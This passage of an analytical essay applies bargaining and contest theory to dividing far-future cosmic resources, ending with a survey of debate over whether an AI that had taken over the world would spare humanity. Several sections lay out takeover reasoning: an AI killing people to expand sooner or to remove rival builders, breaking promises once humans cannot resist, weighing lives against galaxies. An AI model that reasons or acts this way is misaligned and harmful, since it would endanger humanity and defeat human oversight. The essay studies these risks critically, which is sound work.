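If fighting costs nothing, the heirs save nothing by avoiding it. Mara will give Jonas more than half of the early heat only if she gets more than half of the later heat. But once his early advantage is over, he would have less than half of the remaining value coming to him, so he would go back to court. Any agreement that neither heir would ever want to break is therefore worth no more to them than an equal split.

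The table shows the best equal scores they can sustain if Jonas discounts at 2% a year and Mara at 1%. Either can demand a fight at any time, and each has an even chance of winning. The cost is what each would lose by fighting, as a fraction of the value of all the remaining heat.

| Cost of a fight to each side | Years in which Jonas gets all the heat | Share he keeps afterwards | Score for each side |
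|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 40% | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 23 | 30% | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 32 | 20% | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 41 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0% | 0.62 |

The loss is greater when the two parties differ more in patience. If Jonas discounts 100 times as fast as Mara and each would lose 0.1 in a fight, their best equal score falls from 0.97 to about 0.60. Mara can't have more than 60% of the later heat, because Jonas would fight for the other 40%.

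Small instalments also help when each payment makes the recipient stronger. Fearon notes that handing over strategic territory can lead to war only if the smallest possible transfer changes the odds sharply. If the parties can trade land in small enough pieces, they can keep adjusting the terms as the balance of power shifts. But both have to survive the process, because the prospect of future dealings can't protect a party that may not live to take part in them. Fearon compares the worst case to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

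### Transferring power, pledging hostages and separating the parties

The impatient party could also give up its ability to fight as its turn runs out. Fearon observes that a rising state may want to transfer or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make gains too.

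For the full 48-year bargain to hold when fighting itself harms neither side, Jonas's chance of winning a fight must always match what he still has to gain. It can be anywhere between 38% and 62% at the start, but must be between 21% and 38% after 24 years and zero by the handover. Jonas will refuse to leave if it falls too slowly, and Mara will throw him out early if it falls too quickly, as it would if she controlled the spring's defences from the first day.

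A hostage is something valuable that a party will lose if it breaks its promise. Jonas could pledge a family house, but if fighting is free, the house must be worth more to him in year 48 than an even chance of the whole spring. Ideally it would be worth little to Mara, so that she isn't tempted to keep it after he has done his part. Parties who value different things may therefore find it easier to exchange hostages. A valley might be worth a great deal to someone attached to it and almost nothing to someone who cares only about quantity.

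Hostages also make extortion possible. Mara could threaten to destroy the house unless Jonas gave her better terms than they had agreed on. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in their essay for Forethought that even a small risk of threats being carried out could wipe out much of the value that bargaining creates.

Physical separation avoids the handover. If one spring flowed now and another began flowing in 50 years, Jonas could own the first and Mara the second from the beginning. Similarly, an impatient party could take nearby resources while a patient one took distant galaxies that neither could use for a long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that star systems might be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case their first owners could keep them indefinitely. This is uncertain, because new weapons have ended every past period when defence had the advantage.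 Separation also doesn't help when both parties want the same source at different times, such as the light of the Sun.

### Could advanced AI enforce the agreement?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, so that trade would no longer depend on mutual trust. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how such a treaty might work. The two sides would train an AI system to understand the treaty and to have the goal of enforcing it. They would then make sure that all military and law-enforcement AI systems and robots on both sides were loyal to the treaty. They would store copies of the enforcing system in several places and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions' goals had not drifted.

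If this worked, it would solve Mara's problem completely. Jonas could still want to stay in year 48, but no forces would be willing to help him. Each heir could then score 0.618 even if fighting cost nothing, compared with 0.5 under instalments.

The difficult part is for each side to verify that the other's systems are loyal to the treaty, since a single hidden army could be enough to defeat it. Forethought thinks that verification is possible at least in principle, given future advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. Until the parties can check this, using an AI enforcer just means they have to trust whoever built it, instead of having to trust Jonas.

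Timing is also a problem for agreements made before such systems exist. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that rivals such as the United States and China could both gain by agreeing to share future resources while neither knows which of them will end up with more. But it also argues that many of these deals won't be possible by default. Courts generally don't enforce contracts over future income, and treaties between major powers would probably need AI to monitor and enforce them. A reader replied that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals. An early agreement would have to last until the enforcement was ready, and by then one side might be strong enough to refuse it.

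### What happens when news takes years to arrive?

Over interstellar distances, a party could break an agreement and profit for years before anyone could respond. If Jonas cheats at a distance of *D* light years, Mara can't know about it for *D* years, and her response can't reach him for at least another *D* years. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a punishment that arrives from the nearest star, after 8.4 years, has 85% of the weight of an immediate one. From 50 light years away it has 14%, and from 1,000 light years away it has essentially none.

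This can undo even simple cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose both players cooperate, but each would defect for ever if the other did. If Jonas defects, he gains 4 a year until Mara's response arrives, and loses 1 a year after that. At a discount rate of 2%, his gains outweigh his losses if the response takes more than about 11 years. News of his defection has to reach Mara and her response has to travel back, so cooperation fails if they are more than about 5.6 light years apart. The nearest star is just within this range. If he discounted a thousand times more slowly, the limit would be about 5,600 light years, much less than the width of the Milky Way.

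Distance makes surprise attacks easier too. A fleet moving at 99% of the speed of light would arrive soon after the light from its launch. A target 1,000 light years away would have about ten years' warning, compared with 1,000 years if the fleet travelled at half the speed of light. A patient party that relied on reports from far away might therefore learn of a broken agreement only shortly before the attack.

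The natural answer is to station the enforcer in the region itself, so that it can act without waiting for instructions. Mara and Jonas would have to install it before either of them could take control of the region, and they would have to trust it completely. If it made a mistake 1,000 light years away, any correction would arrive at least 2,000 years later.

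## What if they want different kinds of matter or energy?

Parties who want resources in the same place and at the same time can still gain from dividing them if they need different materials. They can also gain if one can use what the other leaves behind, or if a single use of a resource serves both. How much they gain depends on which resources their technology can convert into others.

### Planets for one side and stars for the other

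Suppose settlers want rocky planets to live on, and a rival wants as much energy as it can get. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates how much of each kind of material a civilisation could find within a supercluster, a huge group of galaxies.

| Material | Mass (kg) | Fraction of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Planets and other condensed matter | 4 × 10<sup>42</sup> | 0.001% |
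| Stars and their remnants | 3 × 10<sup>45</sup> | 0.8% |
| Black holes | 8 × 10<sup>43</sup> | 0.02% |
| Gas between stars | 9 × 10<sup>44</sup> | 0.3% |
| Gas between galaxies | 5 × 10<sup>46</sup> | 14% |
| Dark matter | 3 × 10<sup>47</sup> | 85% |

Stars outweigh planets by about 700 to 1. If the rival can turn any planet or star into energy, it values every kilogram of them equally. The settlers value only planets, so they can take every planet and leave the rival every star. The settlers then score 1 and the rival 0.999, instead of the 0.5 that each could expect from a fight.

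### Can two parties share a star?

Planets are not much use without starlight, but they need so little of it that the rival could in principle have almost all of their star's light. The rival might collect it with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around a star.

The main difficulty is that the collectors have to shed all the energy they absorb as heat, and some of it would reach the planet. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that life on Earth could survive inside a sphere of solar cells only if it were larger than Earth's orbit. Even then, a complete sphere would warm Earth by 140°C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters suggests a partial sphere about twice as far from the Sun as Earth, which would generate 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3°C. A rival with linear values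 would refuse this compromise because it would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the power.

A much larger and colder sphere would avoid the problem. At 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero, its inner surface would give off so little heat that Earth would warm by only about a hundredth of a degree.

Cold is also useful to a party that wants to compute. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature. At this limit, a joule can erase 30 times as many bits at 10 kelvin as at room temperature. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, therefore suggests that advanced civilisations might put their computers 100 to 3,000 times as far from a Sun-like star as Earth is from the Sun.

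But cold machines need enormous radiators. Making a sphere ten times colder multiplies the area it needs by 10,000. A complete sphere at 30 kelvin, built from the thin film that Garrett assumes, would have about seven times the mass of Earth. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculates that doubling the mass of a complete sphere increases its computing by only about 20%. He concludes that someone with little material should build as close to the star as the machinery can tolerate. Garrett accepts these calculations but thinks energy might be scarcer than material for a long-lived civilisation. If he is right, the rival has its own reasons to stay far from the settlers.

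### Using the same energy twice

The outer party could also use the waste heat of anyone closer to the star. Using energy turns it into heat at a lower temperature, and an engine can still get work from that heat if it can release the rest somewhere colder. An ideal engine that takes in energy at temperature *T*<sub>1</sub> and releases heat at *T*<sub>2</sub> turns a fraction 1 − *T*<sub>2</sub>/*T*<sub>1</sub> of that energy into work.

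Suppose the star's surface is at 6,000 kelvin, the settlers live in an inner shell of habitats at 300 kelvin, and the rival has an outer shell at 30 kelvin. Wright's equations give the results below. "Work" means any ordinary use of energy that ends as heat, such as transport or growing food, and is shown relative to the star's output. Computing is shown relative to what the outer shell could do alone.

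| Use | Inner shell | Outer shell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, outer shell only | – | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Work, both shells | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.85 |
| Computing, outer shell only | – | 1 | 1 |
| Computing, both shells | 0.095 | 0.905 | 1 |

The work adds up to more than the star's output because the inner and outer computers use the same energy in turn. The total amount of computing stays the same, because at the Landauer limit it depends only on the temperature of the starlight and the temperature at which heat finally leaves. The inner computer does some of the computing that the outer one would otherwise have done.

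The higher total for work doesn't by itself give two rivals a reason to share, since whoever won the star could build both shells. They gain only if one of them has no use for something the other wants. Suppose the settlers can't use heat below 300 kelvin and the rival wants to do as much work as possible. The settlers' waste heat is then worth 0.9/1.85, or 49%, as much to the rival as the whole star, so the value difference *d* is 0.49. If the settlers give up about a third of the direct light, both sides score 0.66.

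The settlers can do better if the rival wants to compute. The settlers' waste heat is then worth 90% as much to the rival as the whole star, so the settlers can have all the direct light and score 1 while the rival scores 0.90. Wright concludes that there is no reason to build inner shells for computing at the Landauer limit. This means two computing parties can't gain by sharing a star, but a computing party and a party of living creatures still can.

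These are upper limits. Wright assumes devices called optical circulators, which let radiation through in only one direction and so stop the outer shell from heating the inner one. He also considers a less efficient kind of engine, which would leave the rival with only about 74% of its computing.

### Would a computing party wait for a colder universe?

Space is getting colder, so a party that wants to compute might be willing to leave the present era to others. Sandberg and colleagues note that the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at about 3 kelvin, will cool to about 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase up to 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it can now. The energy in Earth's mass would be enough for more computing than all the energy in the observable universe would allow today. They suggest that alien civilisations with low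 discount rates may be lying dormant until then, which would explain why we haven't seen any.

If so, a computing party could let others use nearly all the starlight in the meantime. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. The computing party would still be left with more than 99.9% of the energy in the star's mass, if it could release it.

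Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilisation loses nothing by computing now instead of waiting for the universe to cool. To erase a bit, a computer has to move the bit's disorder, or entropy, somewhere else. Moving it into the background radiation takes less energy as the universe cools. But today's universe is full of objects at different temperatures, and an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can move the entropy into the cold one. The number of bits it can erase this way depends on how far the objects are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the background radiation.

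Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting would be worthwhile in their simple model once a civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought everything to the same temperature. Until then, they think the universe's cooling is an extra reason for a civilisation to seize even inert matter. It could use this matter to build containers that trap background radiation, then move entropy into the trapped radiation without losing control of it.

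Their reply seems right about the basic physics, though they warn that a more realistic model of the expanding universe might change the conclusions on both sides. If the reply is right, a peaceful division is less likely, because a computing party would want to use the temperature differences that stars otherwise waste by shining into empty space. But the computing party would want early control of most matter even if Sandberg and colleagues were right, because they expect a dormant civilisation to leave machines behind to stop others from using up its resources.

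Someone who wanted to save a star's fuel might try to stop it from shining. *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (2022) describes how a large mirror around the Sun could make its centre cooler and less dense, so the Sun would burn more slowly and last far longer. Settlers on a planet outside the mirror would get no sunlight.

### When one use serves both sides

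Under value measures, each part of the stock goes to one party or the other. A hybrid good serves both at once, so it can help even two parties who weigh every part alike. Suppose the blissful and wise society in MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay for Forethought produced 80% of the most bliss, and 80% of the most wisdom, that the same resources could produce. If a party that wanted only bliss and one that wanted only wisdom devoted all their resources to such a society, both would score 0.8, compared with 0.5 if they split the resources evenly and each pursued its own goal. In general, a hybrid can improve on an even split if its two percentages add up to more than 100.

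MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about hybrids apply when each view has a very specific best use of resources. Today, someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfying preferences can both support better health care. As people get better at designing lives, the best life on one view differs more from the best life on the other. The most pleasant life might become uniform bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Even people who both want to maximise pleasure might disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently.

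In a simple model, a few such disagreements remove most of the value each party gets from the other's minds. Suppose each party's ideal mind depends on many yes-or-no design choices, and each wrong choice halves the mind's value to that party. If the parties disagree about one choice, each can build its own design with half the resources and get half the usual value from the other's minds. Each then gets 0.75 of the value it would get if all the resources went to its own design. With two disagreements each gets 0.63, with four 0.53 and with ten 0.5005. A compromise design would be worse. If they disagreed about four choices and each gave way on two, each would get only 0.25.

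The model assumes that both parties care about every detail. A hybrid is much more promising if one of them cares about only a few. For example, someone who wants a galaxy to look beautiful from a distance may not mind what the computers inside it are doing.

### What if any material can become any other?

The most serious objection to all these gains is that better technology may reduce the differences between kinds of matter or energy to differences in amount, until both agents value every resource equally.

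The settlers could end up competing with their energy-hungry rival for stars if they have linear values and learn to make planets out of stars. Stars contain 700 times as much matter in total as planets do, so the settlers would want them even if their method were very wasteful.

| Fraction of a star's mass that settlers can turn into planets | Value difference *d* | Score for each side |
|---|---|---|
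| 0 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Elements heavier than helium make up less than 2% of the Sun's mass. Settlers who could extract the elements that make up rock, without creating new ones, might therefore already be close to the 1% row.

Better technology for the rival has the opposite effect. Sandberg and colleagues think dark matter might be usable as an energy source. If the rival could use dark matter and all the gas, it would give up less than 1% of the total mass by leaving every star and planet to the settlers. Conversion reduces the gains from dividing resources most when a party can turn the abundant material its rival wants into the scarce material it wants itself.

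Dark matter may be of little use to someone who wants resources soon and nearby, because the Sun contains almost all the known mass within four light years. A party that only wanted to compute would need matter to build computers from as well as energy to run them. The energy in a computer's mass limits how fast it can run and how much it can store. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, might need very little power, so such a party would want mass-energy mainly as a building material. The Sun contains about 1,500 times as much mass-energy as all the light it will ever emit, so the party would want to take apart the star that its neighbours need for light.

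Dismantling the Sun would take about as much energy as it gives off in tens of millions of years, so the neighbours might have plenty of time to negotiate. They might also accept a substitute, since a lamp could light Earth with less than a billionth of the Sun's power. That would satisfy people who only want light and warmth, but not people attached to the Sun itself.

A stronger party may refuse to give up resources even when it would lose very little. Yudkowsky makes this point about superintelligent AI systems in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. If such a system left a gap in a Dyson sphere for Earth's sunlight, it would lose about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's energy. For someone with $170 billion, the same fraction would be $77, and we don't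 expect billionaires to give $77 to anyone who would like it. Unless the stronger side already cares about the weaker side, the weaker side needs something to offer or a real chance of winning a fight.

### Needing two materials together

Gains can also disappear if a party needs its materials in fixed proportions. A computer, for example, needs matter to build it and energy to run it, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

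Suppose two parties are dividing one unit of matter and one unit of energy. One wants only energy, and the other needs equal amounts of both. If the second party valued matter and energy separately, at 0.5 each, it could take all the matter and a third of the energy, and both parties would score 0.67 out of 1. But if it needs them together, a third of the energy lets it use only a third of the matter. The highest score both can reach is then 0.5, when each takes half the energy, and half the matter goes unused. Extra matter can't compensate the second party for giving up energy, because it needs more energy to use more matter.

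Two parties that each need matter and energy in fixed proportions can still gain from dividing them if their proportions differ. Suppose one needs two units of matter for every unit of energy, and the other needs the reverse. Either would leave half a unit unused if it had the whole stock. Together they can use everything, and each scores 0.67. If the proportions are *r* to 1 and 1 to *r*, each scores *r*/(*r* + 1), the same as two parties with opposite preferences for separate resources.

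This works only if each party would run out of a different material first. With two units of matter and one of energy, both would be limited by energy, and neither could do better than 0.5 without pushing the other below it. The settlers and their rival both need energy too, but a planet needs so little of its star's light that the rival would lose almost nothing by giving it up.

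## When do both sides prefer a division to a fight for everything?

If the stronger side has linear values and doesn't care what happens to the weaker side, it will give up even a small amount only to avoid a fight in which it might lose more.

### What will the stronger side give up?

Suppose Mara and Jonas go to court over a large estate, and Mara's probability *p* of winning everything is less than half. The lawsuit is free, so Jonas's fallback is 1 − *p*. If he lets Mara have a part of the estate that he values at *q* and keeps the rest, he scores 1 − *q*. He therefore accepts this division only if

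*q* ≤ *p*

Mara accepts a division if she values her part at *p* or more, where *p* is her chance of winning a fight for everything. Say she has a 5% chance of winning and wants a boathouse that is worth 0.6 to her and 0.01 to her opponent. If she takes the boathouse and he takes everything else, her score rises from 0.05 to 0.6 and his from 0.95 to 0.99.

If the boathouse were worth 0.1 to Jonas, he would rather go to court than give it up. He could still offer her a half share, or a 50% chance of getting it. Either would leave him no worse off than the lawsuit and would be worth 0.3 to her. But half of something isn't always worth half as much as the whole. For example, people who need all of a planet's sunlight to stay alive may have little use for a fraction of it.

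A very weak party can keep something that a strong one hardly values. Suppose the stronger side values Earth at a ten-billionth of everything it wants. It would rather give up Earth than fight a rival with more than one chance in ten billion of winning. The rival may gain enormously from this deal, but if its chance of winning is one in a million, the stronger side gains only about a millionth of everything it wants. The stronger side would drop the deal if negotiating and monitoring it used up more than that.

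If *p* is zero, the stronger side's fallback is everything it wants, so conceding even a ten-billionth makes it worse off.

If fighting would cause the stronger side losses equal to a fraction *c* of the value of the whole, the condition becomes *q* ≤ *p* + *c*. A side with no chance of winning may therefore still keep a part if the stronger side would lose more by taking it than the part is worth.

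### How much would each side spend on winning?

So far the odds have been fixed, but rivals can often improve their odds by hiring better lawyers or building bigger armies. In the economist Gordon Tullock's standard model of a contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Let *D* be the difference between what a side gets if it wins and what it gets if it loses. A side that spends *x* against a rival's *y* can expect to gain

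*D* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

Each side keeps spending until another unit would add less than one unit to its expected winnings. If the two sides are alike, each stops after spending *D*/4.

If the winner takes everything, *D* is 1 and each side spends 0.25. On average, each ends up with 0.25 instead of 0.5, because the two sides together spend half the value of the prize. If the loser would keep 0.99 of what it wants, *D* is at most 0.01 and each side spends at most 0.0025, a hundredth as much.

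The table applies this to two sides that each value a different part 100 times as much as the other part. The winner always keeps its own favourite part and may also take some of the loser's.

| Fraction of the loser's favourite part that the winner takes | Winner's score before spending | Loser's score before spending | Spending by each side | Average score after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
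| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.025 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Two sides with identical values could also avoid the contest if the winner always left the loser half of everything, but the winner would then give up half of what it wanted. Here the winner gives up only 1%, because the two sides value different things.

A believable promise from just one side can prevent most of the spending. Suppose Jonas would leave Mara her favourite part if he won, but she would take everything if she won. She then gains only 0.01 by winning, while he gains 0.99. In Tullock's model, he spends about 0.01, she spends about 0.0001, and he wins 99% of the time.

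Competition is fairly mild in Tullock's model because a side that spends less than its rival can still win. If the bigger spender always won, two equal sides would each spend *D*/2 on average. Halving *D*, the difference between winning and losing, would still halve the spending.

### Racing with less enmity

Rivals may also sacrifice safety to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

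A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Armstrong and his co-authors call *e* enmity. It corresponds to *D* in the contest above, because it measures how much worse it is to lose to a successful rival than to win.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and then lowering safety only makes its own AI more dangerous, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

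The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams when *μ* is 0.5, a value at which cutting corners can matter more than skill.

| Enmity (*e*) | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | Disaster risk if each team knows only its own | Disaster risk if both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 67% | 2% |

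Less enmity lowers the risk in every column, but only slightly when each team knows only its own capability, so lower stakes don't guarantee a safe race. A team that knows it is weak loses little by cutting safety, because it would rarely win otherwise. A stronger team then cuts its own safety to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Teams with very different aims might also have little enmity if they wanted different resources. A team that cared only about life on Earth would lose little if a team that cared only about distant galaxies won, provided the winner left Earth alone.

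### Why would the winner leave the loser anything?

Once one side has won completely, the loser has no chance of winning, so the winner no longer has the reason to concede that it had before the fight. In the 100-to-1 example, the winner can raise its score from 0.99 to 1 by taking the loser's favourite part too. If the loser expects this, *D* is 1 after all, and each side spends 0.25 on the contest. An earlier promise doesn't help unless something enforces it, as with Jonas's promise to leave the hot spring.

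Without enforcement, a part is safe only if seizing it would be expensive or the winner wants the loser to have it. Let *k* be the value that the winner places on the loser keeping its part, as a fraction of everything the winner wants. When *p* is zero, the winner leaves the part alone if

*q* ≤ *c* + *k*

Several AI researchers have debated how large these quantities would be if an AI system with goals different from ours took control of the world.

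### Would a dominant AI spare Earth?

In these terms, Yudkowsky's argument about Earth's sunlight is that *q* is tiny, about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's output, but *c* and *k* could be zero.

He adds that the size of the solar system hardly matters even if the AI does care. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone could live on 800 gigawatts, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted people to live could supply that much power in a much smaller solar system.

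Some people reply that even a superintelligence would benefit from trading with us. They appeal to Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours of labour to make them, and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

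But in this example, a country that doesn't trade can still produce everything for itself with its own resources. The law shows that trading is better than leaving each other alone, but it doesn't show that trading is better than seizing the other country's land. An AI would choose to trade only if people could use Earth's sunlight to make something it valued more than what it could make with that sunlight itself. Yudkowsky thinks this is unlikely, and compares people to horses, which became unprofitable to feed once there were cars.

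His colleague Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives two further reasons why a completely indifferent AI would not spare us. Burning the biosphere for energy might help it expand sooner and so reach more galaxies. Humans who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival. A reader replied that several AI guards for every person would still use less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

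### How much would it cost to keep people alive?

Yudkowsky compares Earth's sunlight with the Sun's output, but an AI that could spread through the universe would compare it with everything within reach. Earth receives so little of the reachable starlight that, on Ord's figures, the AI would lose more by delaying its expansion for a trillionth of a second than by leaving Earth its sunlight.

The AI would probably lose more from the delay itself. An AI that built factories as fast as possible might boil the oceans, so it would have to slow down to keep people alive. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that this would delay it by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. He estimates the loss at well below a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. This fits Ord's figures, which imply that a month's delay puts about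 one 60-billionth of the galaxies out of reach.

The resources needed also depend on what the AI preserves. Greenblatt thinks that saving Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth of the total. An AI that cares very little about people might therefore save them but not Earth's environment.

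In a reply to Soares, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that even a very slight preference about humans would outweigh the loss of so few resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he points out that people would spend far more than that on many causes, including the welfare of creatures they mostly don't care about. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less. He still thinks a takeover could well kill billions of people, but puts the probability nearer 50% than 99%.

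Greenblatt describes two ways an AI could become motivated enough to keep people alive. Its training might make it care slightly about them, or others might offer it something in return for sparing them. Those others might be aliens it meets later, or parties it can never contact but whose choices it can predict. He estimates an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motivation of either kind, and about a 70% chance that it would have enough to prevent mass deaths from industrial expansion. Allowing for other causes of death, including the takeover itself, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%.

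These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. One reader who accepted the general argument gave no more than a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even a little. The reader thought that training that made an AI care about people for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover too.

Even if the motivation exists, the loss could be much larger than a billionth in some cases. An impatient AI that discounted the future at 2% a year would lose about 0.17% of the total value from a month's delay, roughly 100 million times as much as an AI that cared only about the number of galaxies. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

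Competition between AIs is another exception. If they all delayed by a few days, they would lose almost nothing as a group, but a single AI that slowed down could lose most of its share to the others. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. In such a conflict, *q* could be a large fraction of everything the AI hoped to get.

Finally, the AI might have a slight wish to save people but never act on it. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing minor priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He thinks this failure is plausible but unlikely in an AI managing a huge industrial expansion.

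### Does slight concern buy a slight share?

A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an AI that cared slightly about people might not devote even a slight share of its resources to them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, unless they want variety, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. If saving Earth means giving up a billionth of the reachable galaxies, that could still be a whole galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and an AI that likes people might like the galaxy more.

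Another example shows how easily this could happen. The reader who doubted that the AI would care imagined one that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion units by killing 8 billion people, as much as it could gain from 8 million stars. The reader suggested that such an AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive.

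On Ord's figures, however, a month's delay would put about a quarter of a galaxy out of reach. If an average galaxy has 100 billion stars, the AI would lose 25 trillion units, about 3,000 times as much as it would lose by killing everyone. It would give up millions of stars to save humanity, but would accept a delay of only about a quarter of an hour.

Greenblatt replied that caring slightly means being willing to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, however much those resources could buy. He denied that this requires diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He argued that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, but agreed that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not spare us. The critic answered that caring in proportion to one's wealth is common among humans but a poor fit for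 AI systems trained by reinforcement learning.

The objection seems right for an agent with strictly linear values. If its concern for people has a fixed size, *k* shrinks as the reachable universe grows, while a month's delay still loses the same fraction of that universe. Greenblatt's reply depends on a different kind of motive, more like a reluctance to kill that gives way only when sparing people would mean losing a substantial fraction of one's resources. Humans often have such motives, but that is weak evidence about an AI that has already been willing to take over.

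The same critic pointed out that an AI acting on small motives might use Earth in ways we wouldn't want, for example by maximising its economic output or its beauty. Greenblatt answered that keeping people alive elsewhere would still take few resources. Whether this would satisfy those people depends on how attached they are to Earth.

### Could humans make a fight too expensive?

People might also survive because killing them would be more trouble than it was worth. A reader of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argued that an AI would gain very little from the atoms in human bodies, since it could easily find others. Killing people for their atoms would mean overcoming their resistance and any laws that protected them, and it might make other AIs afraid of the killer. Another reader replied that an AI with sufficiently advanced nanotechnology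 could kill everyone before anyone had time to respond.

Christiano is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about the AI's motives, but he does not expect human resistance to matter much once an AI is very powerful. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to far below one in a billion by spending far less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, both *p* and *c* would be about as small as the share of resources the AI would give up by sparing us, or smaller.

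Humans would have much more bargaining power before an AI takeover than after one. If they had a 1% chance of defeating the AI, and it had linear values, it would rather concede anything it valued at less than 1% of the total than fight. But the AI would have to keep its promise after humans no longer had a chance of winning.

### How would very unequal parties split the gains?

In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong considers a bargain between a republic that spans a galaxy and a slug that may own one leaf. If both parties' wishes counted equally, much of the galaxy's production would go to the slug, and the republic would never agree. Armstrong therefore proposes a rule that reflects how much each side has to offer.

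Each party scores 0 if there is no deal and 1 if it makes all the decisions for both. The two then choose the outcome with the highest total score. If a republic with a galaxy bargains with a slug that has only a leaf, the republic could gain only that leaf by controlling the slug, so one more leaf is worth a full point to it. The slug could gain a galaxy by controlling the republic, so one more leaf adds almost nothing to its score. The chosen outcome therefore follows the republic's wishes almost completely.

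One reader, Wei Dai, pointed out that if two people both want as much as possible of the same resource, whoever starts with slightly more ends up with everything. Armstrong agreed and explained that this nearly always happens when one maximises a sum and the possible outcomes form a straight line. He thought the risk acceptable, because a party that loses in one deal can expect to gain in others, and no party can lose more than it might have gained. Another reader replied that most parties have a rough idea of whether they are stronger or weaker than the others they are likely to meet.

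A slug that hardly cared about anything beyond its own leaf could do much better, because its small possible gain from controlling the galaxy would count as a full point and give its wishes more weight. The reader who noticed this added that the rule would encourage parties to stop caring about things they didn't expect to affect.

The choice of rule matters less if the two sides want different things. Suppose the stronger side has a 99% chance of winning and puts a ten-billionth of its value on Earth, while the weaker side puts 0.9 of its value on Earth and 0.1 on everything else. Armstrong's rule and the Nash solution both give the weaker side Earth and the stronger side the rest. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also gives the weaker side about a hundred-thousandth of the rest. If both sides placed the same value on each part, Armstrong's rule would give the stronger side everything, and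 the weaker side would prefer to fight for its 1% chance of winning.

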